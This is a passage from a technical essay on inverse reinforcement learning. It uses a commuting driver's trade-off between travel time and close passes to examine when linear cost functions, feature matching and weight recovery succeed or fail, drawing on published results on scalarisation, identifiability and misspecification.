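where u₁ and u₂ run from 0 to 1, and k makes the best outcome worth 1. If k₁ + k₂ = 1, the product term vanishes and the utility is additive.

Let u₁ be promptness and u₂ safety, with k₁ = k₂ = 0.4. Then k is 1.25, and the product u₁u₂ has a weight of 0.2. A trip with equal chances of being prompt and safe or late and unsafe has an expected utility of 0.5. If the equal chances are instead of being prompt but unsafe or late but safe, the expected utility is 0.4. This driver therefore prefers the first gamble, whereas every additive utility rates the two equally because both offer an even chance of promptness and an even chance of safety.

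Including u₁u₂ as a third feature makes the utility a weighted sum again, as adding a conjunction did for the simulated outlaw who speeds only when no police are near. But the number of possible interactions grows quickly as features are added. Keeney describes a study in which Yntema and Klem modelled how twenty Air Force pilots judged the safety of landings from cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. Their model allowed interactions and needed eight scaling constants for these three attributes, while an additive model needs three. Keeney thinks simpler forms may still be good approximations when their conditions do not hold exactly, and that different simple forms can cover different regions.

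### A driver who allows one close pass

A fourth trip takes 28 minutes and involves one close pass. A driver who wants to arrive as soon as possible with at most one close pass will choose it. Its cost, minutes + w × close passes, is 28 + w. That is no higher than the slow trip's cost of 30 only if w ≤ 2, and no higher than the middle trip's cost of 24 + 2w only if w ≥ 4, so no w gives the fourth trip the lowest cost.

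| Trip | Minutes | Close passes | Cost with w = 3 | Cost with w = 1 and K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| One-pass | 28 | 1 | 31 | 29 |
| Middle | 24 | 2 | 30 | 36 |
| Fast | 20 | 6 | 38 | 36 |

A graph with close passes along the bottom and minutes up the side explains the failure. Trips of equal cost lie on a straight line with slope −w, and the lowest-cost trip is the first point this line touches as it moves up from below. Whatever its slope, the line can first touch only points on the lower convex boundary, which runs from the slow trip to the middle trip to the fast one. At one close pass, the boundary is at 27 minutes and the one-pass trip is at 28. The one-pass trip therefore has a cost of 28 + w, while the slow and middle trips have an average cost of 27 + w, so at least one of those two has a cost at least a minute lower.

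The maximum entropy model still returns weights for this driver. If the driver takes the one-pass trip every day, the best-fitting weights on minutes and close passes are both about −0.45, which means the model treats longer trips and more close passes as desirable. The fitted model predicts the slow trip 51% of the time and the one-pass trip only 32%. If the designer rules out negative weights, the best fit gives trip time zero weight, and the slow trip is still the most likely, at 44%. The fitting procedure doesn't flag that the cost has the wrong form, but the user could discover this by comparing predicted and actual choices.

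One more feature solves the problem. It is 1 if a trip has more than one close pass and 0 otherwise, and its weight is K. The middle trip then costs 24 + 2w + K and the fast trip 20 + 6w + K. With w = 0, the one-pass trip has the lowest cost once K > 8, and K > 8 is also enough for any w between 0 and 2. With w = 1, K > 3 is enough. The last column of the table gives the costs for w = 1 and K = 10. Whether this driver has a linear cost therefore depends on which features are used.

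The new feature works only if the state includes the number of close passes so far. The feature can then add K when that number goes from one to two. A camera image of the second close pass may look exactly like an image of the first. If so, any feature computed from the image alone has the same value both times, and its total grows in proportion to the number of passes, without a jump at two. The same is true of an encoder that receives a few successive frames.

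K > 8 is also not an absolute prohibition. If a traffic jam lengthened the slow and one-pass trips by half an hour, a driver with w = 1 and K = 10 would accept two close passes to avoid it. A large enough K could prevent this for any finite list of trips, but a driver who would never accept a second close pass has no exchange rate. With a continuous quantity such as the gap between cars, a strict limit violates Debreu's continuity condition, because an arbitrarily small step across the limit can reverse a preference.

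### What weighted sums miss

Researchers in multi-objective optimisation deal with the same geometry, but they start with known objectives and look for the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option beats on one objective without doing worse on another. All four trips are on this front. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) calls the weighted sum the most common way of turning several objectives into one, and notes that it cannot accurately capture points where the front is concave. The one-pass trip lies in a concave part.

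*Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) reports a test on two functions with a concave front, in which 100 runs with evenly spread weights found only extreme solutions. Similarly, in IRL, a linear cost cannot explain why an expert chose an option that no weights make best.

Chebyshev scalarisation avoids this limit by replacing the sum with a maximum. It takes an ideal point, here 20 minutes and no close passes, and scores each option by its largest weighted shortfall from that point. With a weight of 1 on minutes and 5 on close passes, the slow trip scores 10, the one-pass trip 8, the middle trip 10 and the fast trip 30, so the one-pass trip wins. But a maximum does not add up over time steps, so the short calculation that reduced a policy to its feature expectations no longer applies. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) found a smoothed version the most robust of several methods on highly non-convex fronts,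 though the algorithm had to estimate the ideal point as it ran. A form that can represent a choice in principle may still fail in a learning algorithm. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), both linear and ordinary Chebyshev scoring lost solutions that they had found during learning on a small treasure-hunting task. A method that keeps a whole set of undominated options found almost all of them.

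These results seem to conflict with a theorem about Markov decision processes. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with discounted totals and stationary policies, whose choice probabilities depend only on the current state, the achievable averages form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. Every point on its front is then optimal for some weighted sum. The two are compatible because the theorem lets policies randomise. A driver who tosses a coin to choose between the slow and middle trips averages 27 minutes and one close pass, which beats the one-pass trip on average. But on half of all days this driver has two close passes, which the driver with a limit of one would never accept. A linear cost is therefore adequate for experts who care about averages, but can fail for those who care about what happens on each trip.

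### Learning the limit instead of a price

Constraint inference puts a limit on the number of close passes instead of giving each one a weight. In its simplest form, the algorithm assumes that the driver wants to minimise travel time and infers how many close passes the driver will allow. A limit of zero explains the slow trip, one explains the one-pass trip, two to five explain the middle trip, and six or more explain the fast one. This form explains all four choices without a special feature, and a limit of one still allows one close pass when traffic changes.

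A strict limit on close passes can also misrepresent trade-offs. A driver with a limit of two will accept a second close pass to save a single second, whereas many people would want to save more time. The simplest form of this model assumes that the rest of the cost is known. A driver's refusal to take a faster trip looks the same whether the driver has a strict limit or gives close passes a large weight. A combined model can include both, but it requires inferring more.

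The effect of the limit depends on whether it applies to each trip or to the average across trips. If the driver only has to average one close pass per trip, the coin toss is the best policy, and the linear cost with w = 3 makes it optimal because the slow and middle trips then both cost 30. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* argues that many methods framed as constrained optimisation still rely on a weighted sum. A limit on the average therefore adds little to the linear form, but a limit on each trip again needs a state that records the number of close passes.

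### Weights that depend on the situation

The remaining assumption is that one set of weights covers every situation. A driver may give up two minutes to avoid a close pass on a dry road and six on a wet one. A single weight fitted to both kinds of trip falls between the two and is wrong for each. If the state records rain, this can be fixed by keeping the weight on close passes at 2 and adding a feature, "close passes in rain", with a weight of 4. The total weight is then 2 when dry and 2 + 4 = 6 when wet. A network that computes the weights from the context is a more flexible version of this fix.

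The repair fails if the observations don't include the reason for the change. A driver who is late for a flight may accept risks that they would refuse on the way home, but a camera pointed at the road doesn't record the departure time. Weights can also drift over time for unobserved reasons, which makes them harder to infer.

### Why a few desiderata might be enough

*Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (Junca and Leiva, 2025) describes the driver's problem as balancing speed, safety and expense. Linear costs with few terms rest on the intuition that people usually undertake a task for a few such purposes, and that most of what a camera records, such as the colour of the houses, has no bearing on them. If so, an algorithm that considers only a few concerns loses little.

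A linear cost also needs less data because it has fewer weights to learn. Five features have four independent weight ratios, and allowing every pair to interact adds ten more weights. With 50 features, the pairs add 1,225. An algorithm can also try to find every cost function of any form that fits the expert's behaviour. Junca and Leiva report that this is infeasible in large state spaces, because the amount of data required grows rapidly with the number of states.

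However, a few desiderata can still require many features. Safety alone may need separate features for gaps, speed and pedestrians, and each of these may need several steps to capture a threshold. Junca and Leiva note that choosing the basis functions in advance can be nontrivial. They also distinguish costs with arbitrary weights from costs whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The narrower class makes sense for a feature like "close passes", which a designer knows to be bad, but not for an encoder's output whose sign has no agreed meaning.

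The post *Goal completion* gives an example of what happens when the learner has no feature for something the expert cares about. A rocket must dock with a space station quickly, but hard acceleration makes the passengers uncomfortable, so the expert accelerates gently and arrives three turns later than it could. The learner has features for time and docking but none for acceleration. It can match the expert's feature expectations, which are the discounted totals for time and docking, without ever behaving like the expert. To do so, it chooses at random at the start between racing to the station and never docking. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, it would race 97% of the time.

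Adding every possible feature doesn't solve the problem either. Even this small world has 50,000 state-action pairs, and the post warns that a separate feature for each would probably produce a badly overfitted reward. One can always construct a feature that records exactly where the expert and the learner differ, but it would explain nothing about a new situation. The post therefore recommends a fairly short, structured list of candidate features.

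A linear cost assumes nothing about an expert's trade-offs if the features can be anything, even if there are only a few. Any cost is linear in a single feature, the cost itself, with a weight of 1. The claim that experts have linear costs in a few features is strong only if someone fixes the features before looking at the experts' choices. The same features must then explain the choices of many experts, or of one expert in many situations, with only the weights adjusted. We would need experiments to find out how many features this takes.

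### Giving up the fixed weighted sum

A neural cost is the most flexible option. A network maps the state directly to a cost, and training adjusts the whole network to fit the expert's behaviour. It can learn thresholds and interactions that nobody anticipated, if its input contains the relevant information. Junca and Leiva cite a method by Ho and Ermon that handles general classes of cost, but note that the resulting optimisation problem is neither convex nor concave, which limits what anyone can prove about it.

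Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (2024), in *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*, propose an intermediate approach for forward-backward models. To reduce the local blurring of rewards, they compute a reward's correlations with the features in blocks, where each block's features depend on the results of earlier blocks. If the first block places the reward in the top-left corner of a maze, the next can use features that distinguish positions within that corner. In theory, two blocks are enough to represent any mapping from rewards to task descriptions.

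The gains in practice were moderate. Performance at reaching goals with a simulated robot arm improved by a relative 15%, and the benefits were concentrated in tasks that needed spatial precision or differed from the training data. Cetin and colleagues conclude that the model's expressive power was not a key limit in the environments they tested. This is evidence for fixed linear features, but researchers wrote the rewards for those environments, and such rewards may lack the limits and exceptions that people apply when they drive.

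## Why matching features can suffice without the weights

A learner whose trips average 24 minutes and two close passes does exactly as well as the driver who chose the middle trip, whatever weight that driver puts on close passes. Abbeel and Ng used this property of linear costs to derive a guarantee that also covers approximate matches.

Let π be the learner's policy and π_E the expert's. If the true cost is w·φ, the two expected costs are w·μ(π) and w·μ(π_E), and they differ by

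|w·(μ(π) − μ(π_E))| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ(π_E)‖

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a list of numbers. The inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Suppose the learner's trips average 24.5 minutes and 2.1 close passes. The gap between the feature expectations has length 0.51, and the weights 1 and 2 have length 2.24, so the two expected costs differ by at most 1.14. The actual difference is 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.7.

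The weights enter the bound only through their length. Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so the length is also at most 1. A learner with a feature gap of 0.05 then has a cost within 0.05 of the expert's for every such w. The expert does not have to be optimal, because the inequality only compares two policies. Gammelli and colleagues present feature matching as a practical reformulation of IRL that doesn't aim to recover the true weights.

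### Finding a policy that matches

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm alternates between choosing weights and planning. It starts with an arbitrary policy and computes that policy's feature expectations. Then it searches for the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. If this margin is tiny, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the list and searches again. A simpler variant, the projection method, keeps one mixture of the policies found so far and sets the weights to the difference between that mixture's feature expectations and the expert's.

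In the three-trip example, suppose the learner starts with the slow trip, which takes six minutes longer than the expert's and has two fewer close passes. The first weights are then in the ratio 6 to −2, which makes close passes desirable, and the fast trip is best under these weights. The mixture of slow and fast trips closest to the expert's trip is 47% slow and 53% fast, with averages of 24.7 minutes and 3.2 close passes. These exceed the expert's by 0.71 minutes and 1.18 close passes, so the next weights count a close pass as 1.18/0.71 = 1.67 minutes. The middle trip is now best, and by taking it the learner matches the expert exactly with a weight of 1.67, although the expert's own weight was 2.

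In larger problems the algorithm returns a list of policies. For any w, at least one of them does nearly as well as the expert, but which one depends on w. A designer can test them and choose one, or the algorithm can mix them by picking one at random at the start of each trajectory. With k features, a mixture needs at most k + 1 policies.

Abbeel and Ng demonstrated five driving styles in their simulator, some deliberately dangerous, and the learner reproduced the character of each. In one, the expert drove on the ground to the right of the road and returned only to hit cars in the right lane. The expert spent 71% of the time off the road and the learner 73%. But the weights behind the learner's policy were slightly higher for the right lane (0.059) than for the ground beside it (0.056). Other features also had nonzero weights, so this does not prove an error. Abbeel and Ng thought the weights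 generally made intuitive sense, but stressed that their theory guarantees nothing about them.

The maximum entropy model also matches the expert's feature totals by construction. Gleave and Toyer derive its causal version with the weights as multipliers that enforce this match, so the guarantee also applies to a successful fit.

### An adversary that picks the weights

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treat the unknown weights as an opponent's move. The learner chooses a policy, and an adversary chooses the weights that make the learner look worst relative to the expert. They work with rewards. In terms of costs, the learner solves

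min over π, max over w of w·(μ(π) − μ(π_E))

with weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. The value of this game is never above zero, so the best policy does at least as well as the expert for every allowed w. To see why, suppose that the adversary had to move first. The learner would reply with the best policy for those weights, and its cost could not exceed the expert's. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order of moves does not change the value if the learner can randomise over policies.

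The value can also be below zero. If the expert takes 30 minutes and has three close passes, the middle trip is better on both counts, so it has a lower cost under any non-negative weights. A learner that matches features would copy the expert's wasted time and extra close pass. Syed and Schapire criticize Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for this reason, because it ensures that the learner does almost as well as the expert, "but also almost as badly".

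Their algorithm, MWAL, starts with equal feature weights and plans a policy for them. It then increases the relative weight of the features on which the learner does worst compared with the expert, and plans again. The final policy picks one of the planned policies at random. The number of rounds in their guarantee grows with ln k, compared with k ln k in Abbeel and Ng's.

Syed and Schapire compared MWAL with the projection method in a toy driving simulator. One expert drove fast, was indifferent to collisions, and had 1.1 of them per second. The projection method copied both the speed and the collision rate, while MWAL drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. Another expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The projection method again copied the expert, while MWAL drove at medium speed without hitting cars or leaving the road.

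MWAL could improve on these experts because the features encoded that speed is good and that collisions and leaving the road are bad. For features of unknown sign, such as an encoder's outputs, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. If a designer does this for every feature, however, the value of the game becomes zero and MWAL goes back to mimicking the expert. MWAL therefore loses its advantage when features are learned without labels, unless somebody works out which direction is bad.

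### Following the gap without solving for a cost

Both algorithms solve a complete planning problem in every round, which is expensive in a large environment. Ho and colleagues avoid this by changing the policy a little at a time. Their starting point is that the worst-case weights have a simple formula. Among weights of length at most 1, the ones that make the learner look worst are

w = (μ(π) − μ(π_E)) / ‖μ(π) − μ(π_E)‖

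and under them the learner's cost exceeds the expert's by exactly the length of the gap. The algorithm runs the current policy, compares its feature totals with the expert's, computes w and takes one policy-gradient step, a small adjustment of the policy's parameters that lowers the expected cost under w. Then it computes w afresh.

The weights in this method measure the learner's current mistakes. If the learner drives too slowly, w penalises slowness, then switches to penalising speed if the learner overshoots. When the features match perfectly, the formula gives 0/0, so the weights are undefined.

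Small steps guarantee only a local optimum, but on 64 × 64 gridworlds the method reached at least 98% of the performance of an algorithm that finds the global optimum. On a grid with 65,536 states, it took about 4 minutes, while the other algorithm took 10 on average. Because the plain gradient is very noisy, Ho and colleagues also developed a version that limits how much each step can change the policy, which they used for the highway simulation with 610 sensor readings.

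The highway results were mixed. In the aggressive style the learner averaged 148 km/h and the human driver 158, but in the evasive style the learner averaged only 110 and the human 150. Ho and colleagues describe the learned driving as resembling the demonstrations, and it reproduced many differences between styles, but it did not match the expert's speed in the evasive style. Only the policy received the 610 readings, while the cost used features adapted from an earlier driving study, so the experiment did not test whether features learned from observations are good enough to match. Successor Feature Matching, a later method, reduces the same kind of gap between learner and expert using successor features.

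### When the features miss part of the cost

Suppose that the true cost is w·φ(s) + e(s), where e(s) is the part that the features cannot express and is never larger than ε in either direction. Over an endless future, the discounted total of e lies between −ε/(1−γ) and ε/(1−γ). In the worst case the expert is at one end of this range and the learner at the other, so the bound becomes

‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ(π_E)‖ + 2ε/(1−γ)

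Abbeel and Ng mention that performance degrades in proportion to the largest error, and Syed and Schapire include the term 2ε/(1−γ) in their theorem.

If ‖w‖ = 1, the feature gap is 0.05, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the matched part contributes 0.05 and the missing part up to 0.02/0.01 = 2. A total of 2.05 may still be tolerable, since a cost of up to 1 per step can add up to 100. But training the learner to match more closely would help little, because closing the feature gap completely would lower the bound by only 0.05, while halving ε would lower it by 1.

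The extra term is pessimistic when the missing cost is rare. Because ε is the largest error in any state, features that miss a collision cost of 0.5 raise the bound by 100, even if neither the expert nor the learner ever collides. The actual loss depends on how often each of them visits the states where e is large, but the learner has no incentive to avoid those states.

A learner can match the features perfectly and still do worse than the driver who allows at most one close pass. The maximum entropy model fitted to that driver's 28-minute trips matches both averages exactly, at 28 minutes and one close pass per trip. But it mixes all four trips, and about 17% of the trips it generates have more than one close pass. If breaking the limit adds the equivalent of ten minutes to the driver's cost, the learner's expected cost is 1.7 minutes higher than the driver's, a difference that can't be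 detected from the two matched features.

#### Teaching risk

In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) measure how much harm missing features can do. Their teacher has a reward w·φ with ‖w‖ = 1. The learner receives Aφ(s) instead of φ(s), where the matrix A may drop or blend some features. The kernel of A consists of the changes in φ that leave Aφ unchanged, and the teaching risk ρ is the length of w's projection onto this kernel. The risk is 0 when the learner's features contain everything the reward depends on and 1 when they contain none of it.

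A driver's weights of 1 on minutes and 2 on close passes become 0.45 and 0.89 when scaled to length 1. A learner that can only measure time has a teaching risk of 0.89, and one that can only count close passes has a risk of 0.45. These values depend on the units, so measuring time in seconds would change them. If the learner matches the teacher perfectly in its own features, their true rewards differ by at most the teaching risk ρ times the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies.

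Haug and colleagues illustrate the danger with a row of five cells whose rewards rise from −1 on the left to 1 on the right. The learner's only feature records whether it is in the middle cell. The best policy moves right and then alternates between the last two cells, for an average reward of 0.75. Its mirror image moves left and averages −0.75, but spends just as much time in the middle cell. A learner that matches the best policy on this feature may therefore adopt the mirror image instead. The teacher can limit the damage by demonstrating a policy with a lower reward, such as alternating between the middle cell and the one to its right. The mirror image of that policy averages only −0.25.

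The bound was loose in the experiments. On 20 × 20 gridworlds with random rewards, learners with a low teaching risk performed consistently, while those with a high risk varied widely but often did well. High risk did less harm when the discount factor γ was close to 1, because future rewards then lose little value and a learner can do well by identifying one good region and travelling to it.

A teacher can also lower the risk by giving the learner a new feature, for instance by installing another sensor in a car. Choosing the feature that reduced ρ most worked better than choosing at random, but the teacher must know both w and A to make that choice. In IRL the weights w are unknown, so a developer with a frozen encoder cannot calculate the teaching risk of the encoder's features.

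### More features mean more to match

Adding features can shrink the missing part of the cost, but the learner has to estimate each new feature's average from the same demonstrations and then match it. If each of k feature expectations is off by 0.05, the gap has length 0.05 × √k, which is 0.11 for five features and 0.35 for fifty. Some learned features may be impossible to match. For example, if all the demonstrations took place in sunshine, a learner driving in the rain cannot reproduce the average brightness of the sky, however well it drives.

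Abbeel and Ng prove that the learner will be within a of the expert, except with probability δ, if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

m ≥ 2k/(a(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

With δ = 0.05, going from five features to fifty multiplies this number by about 14. The formula doesn't indicate how many demonstrations a project needs in practice. With five features, γ = 0.99 and a = 1, it gives about 530,000, but in Abbeel and Ng's gridworld test, which had 64 features, a few demonstrations brought the learner close to the expert. Irrelevant features still increased the number needed, since the algorithm needed fewer demonstrations when Abbeel and Ng specified which of the 64 regions had a non-zero reward.

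Syed and Schapire obtain a requirement that grows only with ln(2k/δ), so the same change from five features to fifty increases it by about 43%. Their analysis uses the fact that if the absolute values of the weights add up to 1, the error in the cost cannot exceed the largest error in any single feature, however many features there are. They believe that this analysis also applies to the projection method.

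These results assume that the learner knows how the world responds to its actions and so can already plan. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, study learners that must find this out by trial, assuming that the same d features determine both the rewards and the transition probabilities. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, report bounds by Moulin and co-workers for this kind of problem, in which the amount of expert data depends on how large the weights may be but not on d, while the amount of trial and error grows with d³. For any imitation algorithm, the trial and error must grow at least in proportion to d. Adding features may therefore mainly increase the practice that a robot learning to drive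 needs, rather than the demonstrations.

The number of demonstrations needed for general classes of reward is less clear. Li and colleagues' algorithm needs a number proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards. Their lower bound does not contain this logarithmic factor, so a better algorithm might avoid it.

### What a perfect match leaves open

A learner that matches the expert's average cost may still take much bigger risks. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, argue that this matters when experts are people, who often care about the spread of outcomes as well as the average. They prove that, for some experts, no policy based only on the current state and time step can reproduce the expert's spread of returns, even in a three-step task. A policy that also uses the reward collected so far can reproduce it exactly. This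 is similar to adding a count of close passes to the driver's state.

Matching also does not determine the weights, since, as Gleave and Toyer note, many different weights generally produce policies with the expert's feature expectations. Some differences between these weights, such as a change of scale, are harmless. Others change what the best policy does, but perhaps only in states the demonstrations never reached.

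Those differences matter when the environment changes. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), even a slight change, such as more noise in the outcomes of actions, is likely to make a learned policy unusable, whereas the reward still applies. The bound doesn't cover this case, because μ(π) and μ(π_E) both describe behaviour in the original environment. On a new road the expert's feature expectations are unknown, so the learner has to plan with the weights it has. If the new road saves nine minutes but adds five close passes, the driver with a weight of 2 will refuse it, but the learner that matched this driver perfectly with a weight of 1.67 will accept it.

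## When the trade-off weights can be recovered

Any weight from 1 to 3, including the driver's 2 and the learner's 1.67, is consistent with choosing the middle trip. The middle trip has a cost of 24 + 2w, which is no more than the slow trip's 30 if w ≤ 3, and no more than the fast trip's 20 + 6w if w ≥ 1. If the driver always takes the lowest-cost trip, observing more mornings on the same road will not narrow this interval, because the driver will make the same choice every time.

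The uncertainty does no harm on that road. But suppose a new road offers a 35-minute trip with no close passes and a 20-minute trip with six. The two trips have equal cost when w = 2.5. A learner that uses w = 3 chooses the long trip, at a cost of 35, although the short trip costs only 32 at the driver's true weight of 2.

The choice of the middle trip also doesn't determine which of the other two is worse. The fast trip has a cost of 27.2 at w = 1.2, which is lower than the slow trip's, but a cost of 36.8 at w = 2.8, which is higher. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that unless the environment has a single state and two actions, some pairs of rewards likewise have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently.

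Each rejected option gives the learner one inequality, so a larger set of options can narrow the interval for w, even to a single value. Suppose the driver could choose any point on the curve minutes = 18 + 18/(close passes + 1), perhaps by adjusting speed. Two close passes and 24 minutes would then minimize the cost function only if w = 2, because the curve falls by two minutes per close pass there. But this estimate is sensitive to small errors in the driver's choice. If the driver slipped to an average of 2.5 close passes, the calculation would give w = 1.47.

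### Costs that lead to the same choices

Multiplying every weight by ten changes none of an optimal expert's choices, so setting the weight on minutes to 1 only fixes the unit. Setting every weight to zero also fits the data, because all trips then cost nothing and every choice is optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe how Ng and Russell dealt with this in 2000 by picking, from the rewards that fit, the one that best separates the expert's policy from the alternatives. With the weight on minutes set to 1, that rule gives w = 1.67 for the three trips. The middle trip then costs 27.33 and the other two cost 30 each, which is the widest possible margin. But this value comes entirely from the trips on offer, and a driver with w = 2.9 would get the same estimate.

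Potential shaping, which Cao and colleagues credit to a 1999 paper by Ng and co-workers, is a less obvious ambiguity. It adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the cost of each transition from s to s′, where h is any function of the state. Over an infinite trajectory, the discounted additions cancel except for −h(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's cost from that state changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

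In driving, h could be the number of kilometres left to the destination. Without discounting, every completed trip from home to the office has the same total progress, so a learner can give progress any weight and still predict the driver's route. But if the driver were free to turn back, a learner that had put a large reward on progress would wrongly predict that the driver would continue to the office through heavy traffic.

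### What imperfect choices reveal

An expert who sometimes takes a worse trip gives away more than one who never does. In the maximum entropy model, let the probability of a trip be proportional to exp(−β × cost). The number β, called the inverse temperature, measures how strongly the driver responds to differences in cost. With β = 0.5 and w = 2, the driver takes the slow trip 24.5% of the time, the middle trip 66.5% and the fast trip 9.0%. The logarithms of the ratios between these probabilities give two equations:

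ln(P(middle)/P(slow)) = β(6 − 2w) = 1

ln(P(middle)/P(fast)) = β(4w − 4) = 2

Adding twice the first equation to the second gives 8β = 4, so β = 0.5 and w = 2. How often the driver takes each of the two worse trips shows how much worse that trip is, which an optimal driver's behaviour cannot show.

The calculation assumes exact probabilities. Over 20 mornings, this driver has about a 15% chance of never taking the fast trip. If that happens, the best fit is approached as β goes to infinity and w goes to 3, and the learner makes the wrong choice on the new road. A penalty on large weights would prevent this, but the estimate would then depend partly on the penalty.

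When actions also affect later choices, noise alone no longer determines the reward. Cao and colleagues assume that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, and that an observer knows the expert's action probabilities π(a|s) exactly. They prove that the rewards consistent with this behaviour are

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

where λ is the size of the bonus and v can be any function of the state. The function v is the total, including the bonus, that the expert expects from each state onwards. An action's probability depends on its immediate reward and on the prospects it opens up, and behaviour reveals only their sum. One number per state therefore remains free.

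Restricting the reward to a few features can remove this freedom. On the ring road with 12 junctions, a car must move one junction either way at every step, so an unrestricted reward has 24 values, one for each junction and direction. The driver's choices determine only 12 independent probabilities, which leaves 12 values free. If the reward depends only on the junction, two values remain free, a constant for the even junctions and another for the odd ones. These constants don't affect behaviour, because the car always alternates between even and odd junctions. A weighted sum of the cosine and sine features cannot produce either constant, so the driver's behaviour determines both weights, given λ and γ, provided that the driver's true reward is in the span of these features.

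### When the weights are unique

In *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, the probability of a demonstration depends on the weights only through the weighted differences between its feature totals, Φ, and those of other trajectories. Adding a vector u to the weights therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged if u·Φ is the same for every available trajectory. Shaping is a special case of such a change, because its discounted total is the same on every trajectory from a given start. If u = 0 is the only vector that leaves the probabilities unchanged, exact choice probabilities determine the weights.

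Suppose the car uses 0.1 litres of fuel per minute on all three trips. Fuel use is then proportional to trip time, so no record of these choices can separate a dislike of long trips from a dislike of buying fuel. Even if fuel use per minute varied, three trips have at most two independent feature differences and so determine at most two weights. Determining the weights on fifty learned features requires at least 51 different trajectories.

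A combination of features that is nearly constant makes the weights almost as hard to recover. If fuel minus 0.1 × minutes differs by only 0.01 between two trips, an error of 0.05 in the estimated log-ratio can shift the weight on fuel by 5. Cao and colleagues similarly warn that the equations in their theorems must be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the estimated probabilities do not become large errors in the reward.

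Opposing features can also lead an algorithm to the wrong weights. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* reports tests in which a simulated point had to reach a target while avoiding obstacles. One feature pulled the point towards the target and another penalised large values of the state. A rival algorithm left too much weight on the second feature at the end of the movement, which drew the point back towards its start. The new algorithm reached the target, but it failed when its designers removed the regularisation and two other components. They judged success by the cost of the resulting trajectories under the true weights. This is a sensible test of behaviour, but weights quite different from the true ones can pass it.

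A cost function that fits the expert's behaviour perfectly may still fail in another environment. Suppose following closely leads to an emergency stop 10% of the time. A cost of 10 per emergency stop then has the same expected value for every action as a cost of 1 for following closely. In a town where following closely leads to an emergency stop half the time, the first cost has an expected value of 5 and the second is still 1. Skalse and Abate show that, under the standard models of near-optimal behaviour, this ambiguity is harmless in the environment that produced the data. But if the transition probabilities change at all, the worst-case error in the reward is the largest possible on their scale.

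They prove the same for a change in the discount factor. If the learner trains with γ = 0.99 and then plans with 0.98, a shaping term no longer cancels completely. It leaves a remainder of 0.01 times the discounted sum of h over the later states, which can be much larger than the true cost because h can be arbitrarily large. Skalse and Abate consider every possible reward on transitions, including those with an enormous h. Using only a few features and limiting their weights would exclude most of these cases, so the theorem is a weaker argument against such linear costs than against unrestricted ones.

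### Preferences and mistakes

So far the learner has known how the driver turns costs into choices. Now suppose that a driver with w = 2 notices only half of all close passes, and the learner doesn't know this. This driver makes the same choices as an attentive driver with w = 1, taking the slow trip 6% of the time and the other two 47% each when β = 0.5. The two log-ratios therefore give β = 0.5 and w = 1, and nothing in the choices reveals the error. Data from more roads will not help if the driver overlooks half of the close passes there too.

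*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats the general case. It calls whatever turns a reward into behaviour a planner, which includes all of a person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. A driver who takes the middle trip may be minimising a cost with weights of 1 and 2, or maximising that cost while believing they are minimising it. The driver may also take it by reflex and want nothing.

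Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity will not rule out such explanations, however contrived they seem, if an explanation's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, and the "reflex" explanation is probably simpler than any realistic account of human psychology. Their argument depends on the choice of programming language, and they admit that nobody has settled what counts as a reasonable one. Still, requiring a linear cost with sensible features does not rule out the reversed cost, which is also linear. An analyst has to assume something about how people fall short of their goals, and behaviour alone cannot justify that assumption.

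People do not usually drive towards what they dislike, so it is more useful to ask how wrong the assumed planner can be. Skalse and Abate study Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its long-run value. Under this model, an analyst can assume the wrong inverse temperature, β, and still recover the correct ranking of policies. If the true β for the three trips is 0.5 and the analyst assumes 1, the fitted weights are 0.5 and 1 instead of 1 and 2, but their ratio is still correct. Any other error in the model can change the ranking. The same holds for the maximum causal entropy model, while under a model of perfect optimality any error can change the ranking.

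An analyst can assume the wrong temperature and still recover the trade-off only if the overall scale of the weights is free. An analyst who fixes the weight on minutes at 1 and assumes β = 0.1 will fit a w of about 3.1 to this driver, and so choose the wrong trip on the new road.

If the analyst needs only the best policy, the Boltzmann model works under much weaker assumptions about the expert's errors. The errors can follow any pattern, as long as the best action in each state is always the most frequent and no action has zero probability. The proof relies on a reward flexible enough to reproduce any set of action probabilities exactly. A linear cost on a handful of features usually cannot do that, so the result may not hold for it.

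### Weights on learned features

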